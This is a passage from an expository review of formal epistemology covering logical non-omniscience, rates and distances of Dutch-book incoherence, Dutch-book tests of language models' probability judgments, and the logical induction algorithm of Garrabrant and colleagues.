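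Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach of this type can solve Glymour's puzzle and that the classical theory already has a straightforward solution. Garber's condition doesn't ensure that the discovery counts in the theory's favour. If the entries in the first column were 0.05 and 0.35, and those in the second 0.25 and 0.35, the agent's credence in H would still start at 0.30 but would drop to 0.125 on learning that H entails E. Whether or not the approach solves the puzzle, Garber's theorem establishes that an agent can be unsure about entailments without violating the probability axioms.

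This freedom extends only to the new entailment sentences. Garber's agent must still be certain of every propositional tautology in its language, and recognising those is in general as hard as the satisfiability problem. The division can look odd even in simple cases, since the agent must give credence 1 to "if p, then p or q" but may give credence 0.5 to the sentence that p entails "p or q".

Garber rejected proposals, such as Hacking's, to make coherence depend on the agent's logical knowledge, objecting that they would leave too little mathematical structure and would bring in the disputed notion of knowledge. Personal Probabilism largely answers both objections, since its weights over worlds are ordinary probabilities and it defines the worlds without mentioning knowledge. Pettigrew adds that an agent may not yet understand how "H entails E" relates to H and to E, in which case the agent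 would have to learn Garber's condition too.

Gaifman, whose 1982 framework with Snir gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, proposed a much more modest standard in 2004. An agent's probabilities cover only a local algebra, a small set of sentences and their combinations, and have to respect only the logical relations that the agent can establish with limited resources. For example, an agent might want to know whether some 100-digit number N is prime. If its algebra contains "N is prime" and "N is divisible by 3", and it can see that the two exclude each other, its credences in them cannot sum to more than 1. But the algebra need not contain the steps of a full primality test. The agent can therefore base its credence on how common primes are among numbers of that size, about 1 in 230, even though a long enough calculation would settle the question. Garber adds entailments to the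 language as further things to be unsure about. Gaifman instead restricts the language and the deductions so that unknown entailments don't constrain the credences.

### How much ignorance excuses

In the first row of the table for A, B and C, the agent has worked out nothing, so Personal Probabilism permits every combination of prices, even 1 for A and 0 for "A or B". This is the main danger in tying coherence to knowledge, since an agent that never thinks about how its sentences are related counts as coherent whatever prices it sets.

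Sinan Dogramaci raised a version of this objection in 2018. He argued that for any logical truth, somebody might be able to doubt it, so a rule that demands certainty only of what holds in all of an agent's personally possible worlds seems to demand nothing. Pettigrew agrees that there is no sentence everybody must be certain of, but replies that it doesn't follow that nobody has to be certain of anything. He has taught logic for years, has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", and has ruled out every world in which this fails. He would therefore be irrational to give it a credence of 0.5. He could still do so, because ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate mental processes, and the second can fail to reflect the first.

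The reply shows that the norm is not empty, but it doesn't help with the agent that has worked out nothing. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, want a standard between this permissiveness and omniscience. In their main example, Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson hears that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Looking at the note is obviously reasonable. Standard decision theory implies otherwise, because it treats Watson as already certain of the solution, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing. But if the theory dropped its logical requirements, it would allow Watson to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which is plainly irrational for anyone who understands "and".

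The natural compromise would require Watson to respect only the obvious entailments. An agent respects an entailment from A to B if its credence in A is no higher than its credence in B. Elga and Rayo show that this compromise is impossible for an agent with a single set of credences covering every sentence. A long proof can consist entirely of obvious steps. If the agent's credence never falls from one line to the next, it is no lower at the last line than at the first, so the agent also respects the entailment from the first line to the last, even if that entailment is hard to see.

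This result also affects Hacking's scheme. He allowed that a person can know every step of an argument without knowing its conclusion. But if the person also knows the elementary facts about "not", his axioms require the credences to respect each known step, and therefore the whole chain. Suppose someone gives credence 1 to the first line of a 500-step proof and 0.5 to the last. The price must drop at some step in between, though perhaps by only 0.001, and a bookie who knows only that step can profit by selling the person the more expensive ticket and buying the cheaper one. The person can avoid this only by not knowing some of the steps or by not having priced the lines in between.

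Elga and Rayo propose giving the agent more than one set of credences. They describe two people trying to complete a six-letter English word that ends in MT. Both know how to spell "dreamt", but only one of them thinks of it. The other has access to the information when writing an essay but not when solving the puzzle. Elga and Rayo represent this person with an access table, which lists conditions for choice and gives a separate set of credences for each. The person's credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling is high when the word comes to mind and low when it doesn't. Each set is coherent, and the person should choose the option with the highest expected value according to the set for the current condition.

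Logical competence then constrains how the agent's sets of credences relate to one another. As the agent's attention moves, the next obvious consequences must become available to it. Someone following a proof line by line can therefore access each step in turn, but no single set of credences has to respect all the steps at once. The choice of what to think about next becomes one of the agent's ordinary decisions.

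The conditions are hard to specify. Elga and Rayo acknowledge the worry that very fine-grained conditions would turn the table into a list of everything the agent is disposed to do, without explaining any of it. Fragmentation also complicates Hacking's theorem. A bookie could buy a ticket on "some six-letter English word ends in MT" from the struggling puzzler for 0.2, mention "dreamt", and sell the ticket back for 0.9. He gains 0.7 for certain by using a fact that the puzzler already has but cannot access as easily. Whether he "knows no more than the agent" depends on whether the puzzler's knowledge includes what it cannot currently recall.

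### What settles the bet

In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane questioned the strategy of fitting the axioms to an agent's limited logic. They asked what settles a bet on a sentence whose truth conditions the agent cannot compute, since the price of a bet is meaningful only if the agent understands when the bet pays.

Hacking's rule that bets pay when somebody finds out works well for the product of two binary numbers. Both sides can agree to multiply the numbers and accept the result, and the agent can understand that procedure without knowing how it will come out, just as it understands a coin toss. The rule works less well for general claims. One exception refutes the claim that every number has a certain property, but confirming it takes a proof. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in such a claim. It thinks somebody has a 10 per cent chance of finding a proof if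 the claim is true, and a 50 per cent chance of finding an exception if it is false. A bet on the claim then has a 0.09 probability of being won and a 0.05 probability of being lost. If the price is refunded when nobody finds out, a fair price is 0.09 divided by 0.14, or about 0.64, which is well below the agent's credence. If nobody can ever prove or refute the claim, the bet is never settled, so any price is equally safe.

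The accuracy argument doesn't need anyone to settle a bet, but it has to measure accuracy in logically impossible worlds, such as one where the fifth digit of the product is 1. Pettigrew requires only that each world makes each sentence true or false, and he takes no position on what such worlds are. This is enough for the mathematics, but it leaves open what it means for a credence to be accurate in a world that could not exist.

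Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane also asked why anybody's uncertainty should match a restricted logic. This is a strong objection to any fixed limit on inference rules or proof length, because the gaps in people's logical knowledge are irregular. Someone may know from a newspaper that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, yet be unable to check a page of algebra. Pettigrew can accept any pattern of gaps, since his norm starts from whatever worlds the agent has left open. But a norm that adapts to every gap can't be used to criticise the gaps. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prefer to keep the classical axioms and measure how far an agent falls short of them.

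## Measuring incoherence and reasoning with it

If the classical axioms stay as they are, any agent that is unsure of a remote digit of pi is incoherent, but we can still ask how incoherent it is. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, motivate this question with an example about rounding. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely. Credences rounded to ten decimal places add up to 0.0000000001 less than 1, and credences rounded to two places add up to 0.01 less than 1. A bookie can exploit both, but the agent loses a hundred million times as much on the same tickets with the cruder rounding.

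### Three rates of incoherence

Doubling every bet doubles the agent's loss but doesn't make its credences any worse. A measure of incoherence therefore has to divide the loss by the size of the bets. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) considers several divisors. It calls the agent the Bookie and its opponent the Gambler, but in this report the bookie is the opponent, who chooses the bets.

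- The rate of loss divides the agent's sure loss by the most the agent could lose on each bet taken separately, added up.
- The rate of profit divides it by the most the bookie could lose on each bet, added up.
- The neutral rate divides it by the total stakes, where the stake of a ticket is the amount it pays if it wins.

In each case, the rate of incoherence is the highest figure the bookie can reach by choosing the bets well.

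Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in each of three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. For each outcome, the bookie sells it a 0.50 ticket that pays 1 if that outcome happens. The agent pays 1.50, collects 1, and loses 0.50 for certain. On each ticket, taken separately, the agent could lose the 0.50 it paid, so its exposure is 1.50. The bookie could also lose 0.50 on each ticket, so its exposure is also 1.50, and the stakes total 3.

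| Rate | Credences 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Credences 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate of loss | 0.50/1.50 = 1/3 | 0.50/1.50 = 1/3 |
| Rate of profit | 0.50/1.50 = 1/3 | 0.30/0.70 = 3/7 |
| Neutral rate | 0.50/3 = 1/6 | 0.50/3 = 1/6 |

*How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) compares the bookie's rate of profit against these two sets of credences, which both sum to 1.5. Against 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the bookie does best by selling all three tickets in equal amounts. Against 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the bookie earns a better rate by leaving out the third ticket, which would risk 0.80 to gain 0.20. The agent then pays 1.30 for the other two tickets and collects at most 1, so the bookie gains at least 0.30 on an exposure of 0.70.

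Schervish and colleagues also apply the rate of loss to a statistician who uses one observation to decide whether an average is 0 or 1, and who always tests the value 0 at the 5 per cent level, however noisy the observation is. If the two mistakes are equally bad, this test is the best choice for somebody whose credence in the value 0 is about 0.76 when the observation's standard deviation is 1, and about 0.67 when it is 2. The amount of noise is not evidence about which value is correct, so the credence should be the same in both cases. A bookie who trades on the difference can impose a rate of loss of about 0.083 on the statistician.

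### The rate for a mathematical claim

An agent that pays 0.10 for a ticket on a false arithmetical claim is certain to lose 0.10, which is also the most it could lose, so its rate of loss is 1. The rate would also be 1 if the agent had paid 0.90. The rate of profit is undefined at either price, because the bookie risks nothing and the divisor is zero. Only the neutral rate distinguishes the two prices, with values of 0.10 and 0.90, which is why Seidenfeld and colleagues recommend it. For a single claim that mathematics settles, the neutral rate is the gap between the agent's credence and the truth value.

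This makes the rate a poor guide to what the credence should be. Suppose an agent's evidence supports a credence of 0.7 in a conjecture. At that credence, its rate is 0.3 if the conjecture is true and 0.7 if it is false, so the agent expects a rate of 0.42. If it raised its credence to 1, the rate would be 0 or 1, with an expected value of 0.3. An agent that tried to minimise its expected rate would therefore round its credence in every open question to 0 or 1. The same odd advice follows from trying only to avoid sure losses. Squared error does not have this fault, since its expected value is 0.21 at a credence of 0.7 and 0.30 at a credence of 1. The rates are more useful for deciding what to do next with credences the agent already has.

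### Pricing a new bet from incoherent credences

An agent that knows it is incoherent may still have to price another bet. A coherent agent prices a bet at its expected value, which is the sum of the possible payments, each multiplied by the agent's credence in that outcome. An incoherent agent can calculate the same sum, but the result is called a pseudo-expectation.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in each of three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes. The credences sum to 0.9, and the bookie's rate of profit is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. The agent then prices a ticket on "the first or the second". The pseudo-expectation is 0.6, but 0.1 of credence is missing, and it might belong to an outcome in which the ticket pays. Schervish and colleagues prove that the rate of profit stays at 1/9 for any price from 0.6 to 0.7 and rises for any price outside that range. In general, the prices that don't raise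 the rate equal the pseudo-expectation plus the missing credence multiplied by any amount between the ticket's lowest and highest payments. If the credences sum to 1, the only such price is the coherent one.

The same rule covers bets that the bookie refunds under some condition. Suppose the agent prices a ticket on the third outcome that is refunded if the second occurs. Any price from about 0.43 to 0.57 is safe. A coherent agent would set the price by dividing its credence in the third outcome by its combined credence in the first and third. Here that gives 0.5, which is within the range. Schervish and colleagues show that this ratio is always safe when the credences sum to less than 1, and Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that an agent need not be coherent to favor Bayes' rule.

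### Learning a mathematical constant by sampling

An incoherent agent can also learn. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider an agent that makes repeated independent observations to find an unknown quantity. Its starting credences over the possible values may be incoherent, as long as they rule out no value. But its probabilities for the observations given each value must be coherent, and they must differ from one value to another. If such an agent updates by Bayes' rule, with probability 1 its credences concentrate on the true value and its neutral rate of incoherence falls to zero.

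Their example uses the largest square that fits inside a circle, which covers 2/π of the circle's area. An agent that knows pi only as far as 3.14159 can work out that this fraction begins 0.6366, but cannot tell whether 0.63662, which is very slightly too high, is a good price for a ticket that pays 1 if a random point in the circle lands in the square. To learn more, it can draw random points in a circle of radius √2, whose inscribed square has corners at (±1, ±1). A point is in the square if both its coordinates are between −1 and 1.

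Suppose the agent starts by treating every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is incoherent, because the fraction follows from geometry. Its estimate is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.137, and this error is also its neutral rate for a bet that pays the fraction. If 6,370 of the first 10,000 points land in the square, its estimate becomes 6,371/10,002, or 0.63697, and the rate drops to about 0.0004. Each further decimal place takes about a hundred times as many points. The calculation by Seidenfeld and colleagues uses 10¹⁶ points to reach more than 99.9 per cent confidence that the sixth decimal of pi is 2.

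I. J. Good proposed a way to get the same answer without incoherence. He imagined a statistician who tells her assistant, the Statistician's Stooge, to withhold information from her. In the circle example, the Stooge draws the points and reports whether each one falls in a region S, without revealing that S is the inscribed square. The statistician can then coherently treat every value for the area of S as possible. She updates on the reports, and the Stooge, who knows that S covers 2/π of the circle, translates her conclusion into one about pi.

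The arithmetic is the same in both versions. The Stooge's version still breaks the principle that an agent should use all its evidence, although the assistant now breaks it instead of the statistician. Seidenfeld and colleagues add the practical objection that the statistician would have to state precisely what she knows about pi before she could choose a suitable substitute for the original quantity. An agent that tolerates some incoherence needs neither this statement nor an assistant. But both methods require an experiment in which the agent knows the probability of each result given each possible answer, and most open conjectures have no comparable experiment.

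The convergence result also concerns the long run. Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, argues that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent less coherent, depending on the data it receives. For example, suppose an agent has credence 0.1 in a rare event E, 0.08 in "E and A" and 0.08 in "E and not A". The last two should sum to 0.1 but sum to 0.16, which gives a neutral rate of 0.02. If E occurs, the agent divides by 0.1 and gets credence 0.8 in both A and not A, with a neutral rate of 0.3. If E does not occur, all three credences fall to 0 and the incoherence disappears. Two agents with the same credences and the same learning rule can therefore end up with very different degrees of incoherence through luck alone.

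### Distance from the nearest coherent credences

As with the triangle of claims about A, B and C, the neutral rate is the distance to coherence, meaning the furthest that any price has to move to reach the nearest coherent set. For three credences of 0.5, the nearest coherent prices are 1/3 each, at a distance of 1/6. The bookie has no sure profit at the coherent prices, and moving each price by at most 1/6 can add at most 1/6 for every unit staked, so no Dutch book can guarantee more than that. Dragonevskiy uses a minimax theorem from game theory to prove that the bookie can always reach this limit, and credits the equivalence between the rate and the distance to earlier work, including a 2015 paper by De Bona and Finger. Computing the distance is at least as hard as checking coherence, because prices are coherent exactly when the distance is zero.

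Dividing by the total stakes has the drawback that the rate reflects only the worst fault. Suppose an agent prices ten unrelated claims, and the negation of each, at 0.6. Its neutral rate is 0.1, the same as if it had mispriced only one claim and its negation. Schervish and colleagues also allow division by the largest single stake, which gives 0.2 for one such pair and 2 for all ten. This measure corresponds to a different distance, the total price change needed for coherence. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel, 2015) compares Dutch book measures with distance measures and argues that one of the Dutch book measures and its matching distance capture overall incoherence particularly well.

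An agent that can't reach coherence has reason to care about its distance from coherence only if getting closer does some good. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel proved that, from any incoherent credences, there is a way of moving towards coherence that makes the agent more accurate whatever happens and also reduces its guaranteed loss. Konek illustrates this in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* with Joshua, who has credence 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5.

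| Credence in heads and in tails | Inaccuracy, however the coin lands | Neutral rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 each | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 each | 0.545 | 0.15 |
| 0.49 each | 0.5002 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 each | 0.50 | 0 |

Inaccuracy is again the total squared error. The neutral rate falls because coherent prices have no exploitable gap, so mixing them with Joshua's prices shrinks the gap proportionally. Joshua benefits from every step, even if he stops halfway.

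The theorem shows that some path towards coherence has these benefits, but it doesn't imply that a more coherent agent is always better off than a less coherent one. Credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in no rain are slightly incoherent, while credences of 0.1 in rain and 0.9 in no rain are coherent. If it rains, the incoherent pair is far more accurate.

### When a partial repair makes an agent worse off

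Now suppose Joshua knows that the coin lands heads only 20 per cent of the time. His credence in heads was right, and the mistake was in his credence in tails. Konek offers him two options. F pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, while G costs him 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. At the coin's true chances, F is worth 3.8 on average and G 4.6.

An agent who consults a credence in heads should choose G if that credence is below 1/3. Joshua's is 0.2, so he correctly chooses G. If he moves towards 0.5 and 0.5, his credence in heads passes 1/3 and he switches to F. Consulting his credence in tails would lead him to choose G only if it passed 2/3, and it stops at 0.5. His guaranteed loss therefore shrinks at every step on this path, but his choices can only get worse. If he instead keeps his credence in heads at 0.2 and raises his credence in tails towards 0.8, the same total change in his credences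 reduces the guaranteed loss by as much, and his choices can only improve.

Konek concludes that resistance to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. He would keep Staffel's strategy but replace guaranteed loss with a scoring rule for the quality of the decisions that credences lead to. If the scoring rules for accuracy and decisions are similar enough, some path towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both. This correction seems right, because moving towards 0.5 and 0.5 was sensible for somebody who knew nothing about the coin but harmful for Joshua, who had evidence that the move left out.

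An agent can also do damage by repairing one axiom at a time. Suppose the agent with credence 0.5 in each of three outcomes prices a ticket on "the first or the second" at 0.8. The third axiom requires this price to equal the sum of the two separate credences, which is 1. Raising the price to 1 satisfies the axiom, but the bookie can then sell the agent this ticket and a ticket on the third outcome for a total of 1.50, and only one of them will pay. The agent loses 0.50 on stakes of 2, which raises the neutral rate from 1/6 to 1/4. The original price of 0.8 was safer because it was closer to 2/3, the price in the nearest coherent set. The rate of loss is 1/3 at either price, so whether the repair did any harm depends on the measure.

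### Dutch books against language models

These measures are easy to apply to language models because an experimenter can ask a model for thousands of prices. Two preprints from autumn 2026, not yet peer reviewed, report Dutch books against language models. Neither tested the strongest models of that year.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used questions about future events from the benchmark ForecastBench, such as whether a coming Spider-Man film would score at least 95 per cent on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B for probabilities in 30 scenarios, ten for each of three requirements:

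- The probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must sum to 1.
- A claim must not be more probable than something it implies.
- Two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability.

For almost every combination of model and requirement, more than half the scenarios yielded a Dutch book when each question was asked in a separate chat. When related questions were asked in the same chat, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma.

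Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting beliefs to keep consistent between chats. The results fit that explanation, but a model that can see its earlier answer of 0.7 can produce a coherent 0.3 for the negation by subtracting from 1, whether or not 0.7 was sensible. The reported shares of exploitable scenarios also ignore the size of the loss, so probabilities that total 1.02 can count as much as probabilities that total 1.80.

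Dragonevskiy measured the size of the incoherence, in neutral terms, for four small models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A model's credence in a claim was the probability that its reply would begin with an affirmative answer. The prompts came in several formats, including a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The claims covered invented objects and real facts such as capitals and the heights of mountains. The main tests used negations, paraphrases, conjunctions and chains such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C, so A is higher than C".

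| Model | Median loss, main tests pooled | Median loss on negations, Russian / English | Mean loss between the two formats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.024 | 0.472 / 0.165 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.000 | 0.177 / 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0001 | 0.038 / 0.105 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.019 | 0.052 / 0.117 | 0.070 |

Dragonevskiy registered the pooled median in advance as the measure, with a rule that values below 0.05 for every model would count as negligible. All four models fell below that threshold. The other columns come from an analysis after the fact, so they are weaker evidence, but they are useful because a model that answered "yes" with certainty to everything would pass the tests on paraphrases, conjunctions and chains and fail only on negations. Its loss there would be 0.5, the largest possible on a pair of tickets. The smallest model's median of 0.472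 in Russian is close to that limit.

The losses between formats come from buying a ticket at the model's price in one format and selling it at its price in the other. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more than 0.25 this way on 13.3 per cent of the claims. Its faults on negations and paraphrases were concentrated where it seemed uncertain about the facts. Its median loss was zero on capitals, but 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers.

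Dragonevskiy attributes such gaps partly to training on text by writers who disagree. Suppose half of them assert a claim, half deny it, and a reader can tell from a passage's style which group wrote it 80 per cent of the time. A model that predicts the text as well as possible gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in one style and 0.2 in the other. Both are correct predictions of the text, but if the model bets at these probabilities, a bookie who can choose the style can buy a ticket on the claim for 0.20, sell an identical one for 0.80, and keep 0.60 whether or not the claim is true.

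A model can also have near-zero loss and be overconfident. Credences of 1 in a falsehood and 0 in its negation are coherent with each other, so no Dutch book can be made from bets on those two claims alone. Dragonevskiy found that the 7-billion-parameter model was close to certain on nearly every kind of test, while its pooled loss was close to zero. Some of the apparent gain in coherence in the larger Qwen models is therefore just greater confidence.

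Dragonevskiy replaced the smallest model's credences in 412 real-world claims with the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent on negations but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent on paraphrases. The fall is consistent with the theorem about moving credences closer to coherence, which guarantees a smaller squared error but not more correct answers.

Dragonevskiy also trained the smallest model with a penalty equal to the profit of the best available Dutch book. The median loss on new negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four training runs ended with coherent but useless credences, which were either all near 0.5 or extreme and no longer tracked the truth. Adding a penalty for squared error on known facts mostly fixed this. Over ten runs, the median loss on negations was 0.0015, and accuracy on facts was 84.8 per cent, against 83.2 per cent for models trained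 on the facts alone. With the same settings, one of four runs of the 7-billion-parameter model still collapsed, answering only 51 per cent of factual questions correctly.

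## Limiting the bookie: logical induction

Hacking limited what the bookie in the Dutch book argument knows, whereas *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) limits how much he can compute. It also changes the test, so that an agent fails only if some bookie with limited computing power can keep winning from it without limit while risking a limited amount.

Limiting the bookie responds to the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that the classical bookie can win just by knowing one logical fact that the agent lacks. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, repeats the objection.

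The new test also fills a gap in Hacking's scheme. His axioms permit doubt about unproved claims without determining how strong it should be, so a bettor could, for no reason, give a credence of 0.9 to the claim that a remote digit of pi is 7. Logical induction determines the strength of doubt in many cases, but only in the long run.

### Daily prices and slow proofs

The agent keeps a list of prices for the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises the list every day. As before, a price is a credence, and a ticket on a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. Garrabrant and colleagues call the tickets shares and the sequence of price lists a market. The prices on a given day can be any fractions from 0 to 1 that a program can calculate, and they don't have to satisfy any axioms.

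Giving each price a date distinguishes what the agent has worked out so far from what it could work out. Most people know immediately that "1 + 1 is even" is true, but they have to count if the sentence contains a long sum of ones. An agent that hasn't counted yet can set the price at 0.5 today and correct it tomorrow.

Meanwhile, a deductive process releases theorems. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, each containing the one before. In the standard example, the set for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The process works like a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The agent can read the database, but its prices are meant to be good before the proofs arrive.

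### Traders

A trader is a betting strategy that takes the bookie's place. For each day, it specifies how many tickets to buy or sell on each of a finite number of sentences, depending on the prices up to and including that day.

Traders have to be efficiently computable, meaning a program can write out the strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. A trader can therefore use more computation on later days, but not an amount that grows exponentially.

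Their orders must also change continuously with the prices. A trader may not buy a ticket at every price below 0.5 and sell one at every price from 0.5 upwards, because its order would jump at 0.5. It may buy one ticket at 0.4 or less, sell one at 0.6 or more, and change its order steadily in between. The second trader places no order at 0.5, whereas the first trades at every price, and the algorithm for setting prices relies on this difference.

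A trader doesn't need an opinion about whether a sentence is true. For example, one trader in the 2016 paper compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper ticket and sells the more expensive one, in amounts proportional to the price difference.

### Unlimited gain from limited risk

The deductive process also determines how to value a trader's tickets. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence released so far true. Many plausible worlds are logically impossible, like some of Pettigrew's personally possible worlds, and are ruled out only as proofs arrive. However, plausible worlds always obey propositional logic, while Pettigrew's may not.

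A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus 1 for each ticket it holds on a sentence true in that world, minus 1 for each such ticket it has sold. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day, a trader buys one ticket a day, and the process releases the theorem on day 10.

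| Day | Tickets held | Total paid | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 9 | 4.50 | −4.50 | +4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.00 | +5.00 | +5.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.00 | +50.00 | +50.00 |

The trader never risks more than 4.50, and its gains grow forever, so it exploits the agent. If the process never settled the sentence, the possible losses would grow as fast as the possible gains, so the same strategy would not exploit the agent.

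A trader can also exploit prices on sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither proves nor refutes A or B separately. A trader buys ten tickets on A at 0.20 each and ten on B at 0.30 each, for a total of 5. Once the process releases "A or B", at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world. The tickets are worth at least 10, so the trader is at least 5 ahead, even though no proof will ever show which tickets win. If the agent keeps offering these prices, the trader's gain has no limit. This partly answers Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's question about what settles a bet, because the prices of unsettled bets still constrain one another.

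A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, and their proof gives an algorithm for constructing one.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm works through a list of all efficiently computable traders, adding one each day, so that n traders are active on day n.

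If the algorithm simply added up the traders' orders, one reckless trader could lose without limit and cancel out the gains of a good one. The algorithm therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. It scales down a copy's orders if they could take the copy's losses beyond its budget in some plausible world. If a copy's budget is more than the trader would ever risk, the copy trades exactly as the original does.

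The algorithm then combines all the copies into one large trader. The copy of trader number k with budget b gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b), which is smaller for later traders and larger budgets. Since a copy can't lose more than its budget, the weighted losses of all the copies can't total more than 2.

Next, the algorithm looks for prices at which this combined trader has almost nothing to gain. To show that such prices exist, we can define a rule for adjusting any list of prices for the sentences it trades in. The rule raises each price by the number of tickets the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The trader's orders change continuously with the prices, so the adjustment is continuous too, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys a ticket only if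 its price is already 1 and sells one only if its price is already 0, so it can't gain from either trade, whatever turns out to be true.

For example, suppose one trader buys 0.8 − p tickets on a sentence when the price is p, where a negative number means selling. A second trader, with three times the weight, buys 0.2 − p. Their combined order is (0.8 − p) + 3(0.2 − p) = 1.4 − 4p, which is zero at p = 0.35. At that price, the first trader buys 0.45 tickets and the second, after weighting, sells the same number. If the process later proves the sentence, the first trader gains about 0.29 and the second loses the same amount. If this keeps happening, the second trader's budget runs low, its orders shrink, and the price moves towards 0.8.

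An exact fixed point might involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough. On day n, it accepts prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ in any world. Over all days, these gains add up to at most 1.

Suppose that some trader exploited the market. Its possible losses would have a limit, so one of its copies would have enough budget to trade without restriction. That copy's gains would be unlimited, even when multiplied by a fixed weight. The other copies can lose only 2 between them, so the combined trader's gains would also be unlimited. But the combined trader's gains can't exceed 1, so no trader can exploit the market. The argument still holds if the trader starts late, because the few days it misses can change its total by only a fixed amount.

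The weights also limit what each trader can win. A copy's weighted gain can't exceed 3, because the combined trader gains at most 1 and the other copies together lose at most 2. Trader number k with budget b can therefore gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b). With a budget of 1, the limit is 6,144 for the tenth trader and about 7.6 × 10³⁰ for the hundredth.

### Coherence in the limit

The price of each sentence in a logical inductor converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever, a trader could buy a ticket at each low and sell it at the next high. It would gain at least 0.2 each time and never have more than 0.4 at risk.

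The limiting prices are coherent in the full classical sense. They match a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with all the theorems the process will ever release. For each axiom of probability, the proof describes a trader that would exploit a violation. If the price of a theorem settled at 0.9, a trader could wait until the theorem was proved, then buy a ticket on it every day and gain 0.1 each time. Suppose instead that A and B exclude each other, and the prices of A, B and "A or B" settle at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Once the process has shown that A and B exclude each other, a trader can sell one ticket on A and one on B for 0.7 in total and buy one on "A or B" for 0.6. The payments cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 0.1 a day.

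This is consistent with the theorem that no computable prices for arithmetic are coherent, because each day's list is computable but the limit is not. So no algorithm can compute, for every sentence, a day after which its price will stay within a given distance of the limit. If one could, we could compute the limiting prices to any desired accuracy by waiting until that day. An agent using logical induction therefore has no general way to know how close its credences are to settling. Mercier and colleagues dislike this feature of prices that are computable only in the limit.

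Sentences that the theory never settles have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards 0. A trader could spend 0.50 on a ticket when the price dropped below 1/2, 0.25 on another below 1/4, and so on. It would never spend more than 1 in total, but it would collect more and more tickets, and there would always be a plausible world in which all of them won.

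If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic never becomes certain of that consistency, so it violates Gaifman's condition that credence in a general claim should match the limit of credence in its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this violation because no computable method of revising credences can both satisfy the condition and be coherent in the limit.

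The inductor does assign high prices to the theory's consistency up to any finite proof length. If f is a computable function, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it was refuted would price these sentences equally well. But a logical inductor also learns to assign low prices to the consistency of inconsistent theories if a program can list them efficiently, even when their shortest proofs of a contradiction are extremely long.

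Coherence in the limit is not very demanding by itself, and an algorithm Demski published in 2012 already achieves it. An agent could satisfy it while having terrible credences in every sentence until a proof was found. Logical inductors are more interesting because of what they learn before then.

### Recognising patterns before the proofs arrive

Imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof shows this for all inputs at once. For any single input, we can prove it by running the program, but the running time grows very quickly with the input. Each claim of the form "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is then a theorem that is easy to write down but slow to prove.

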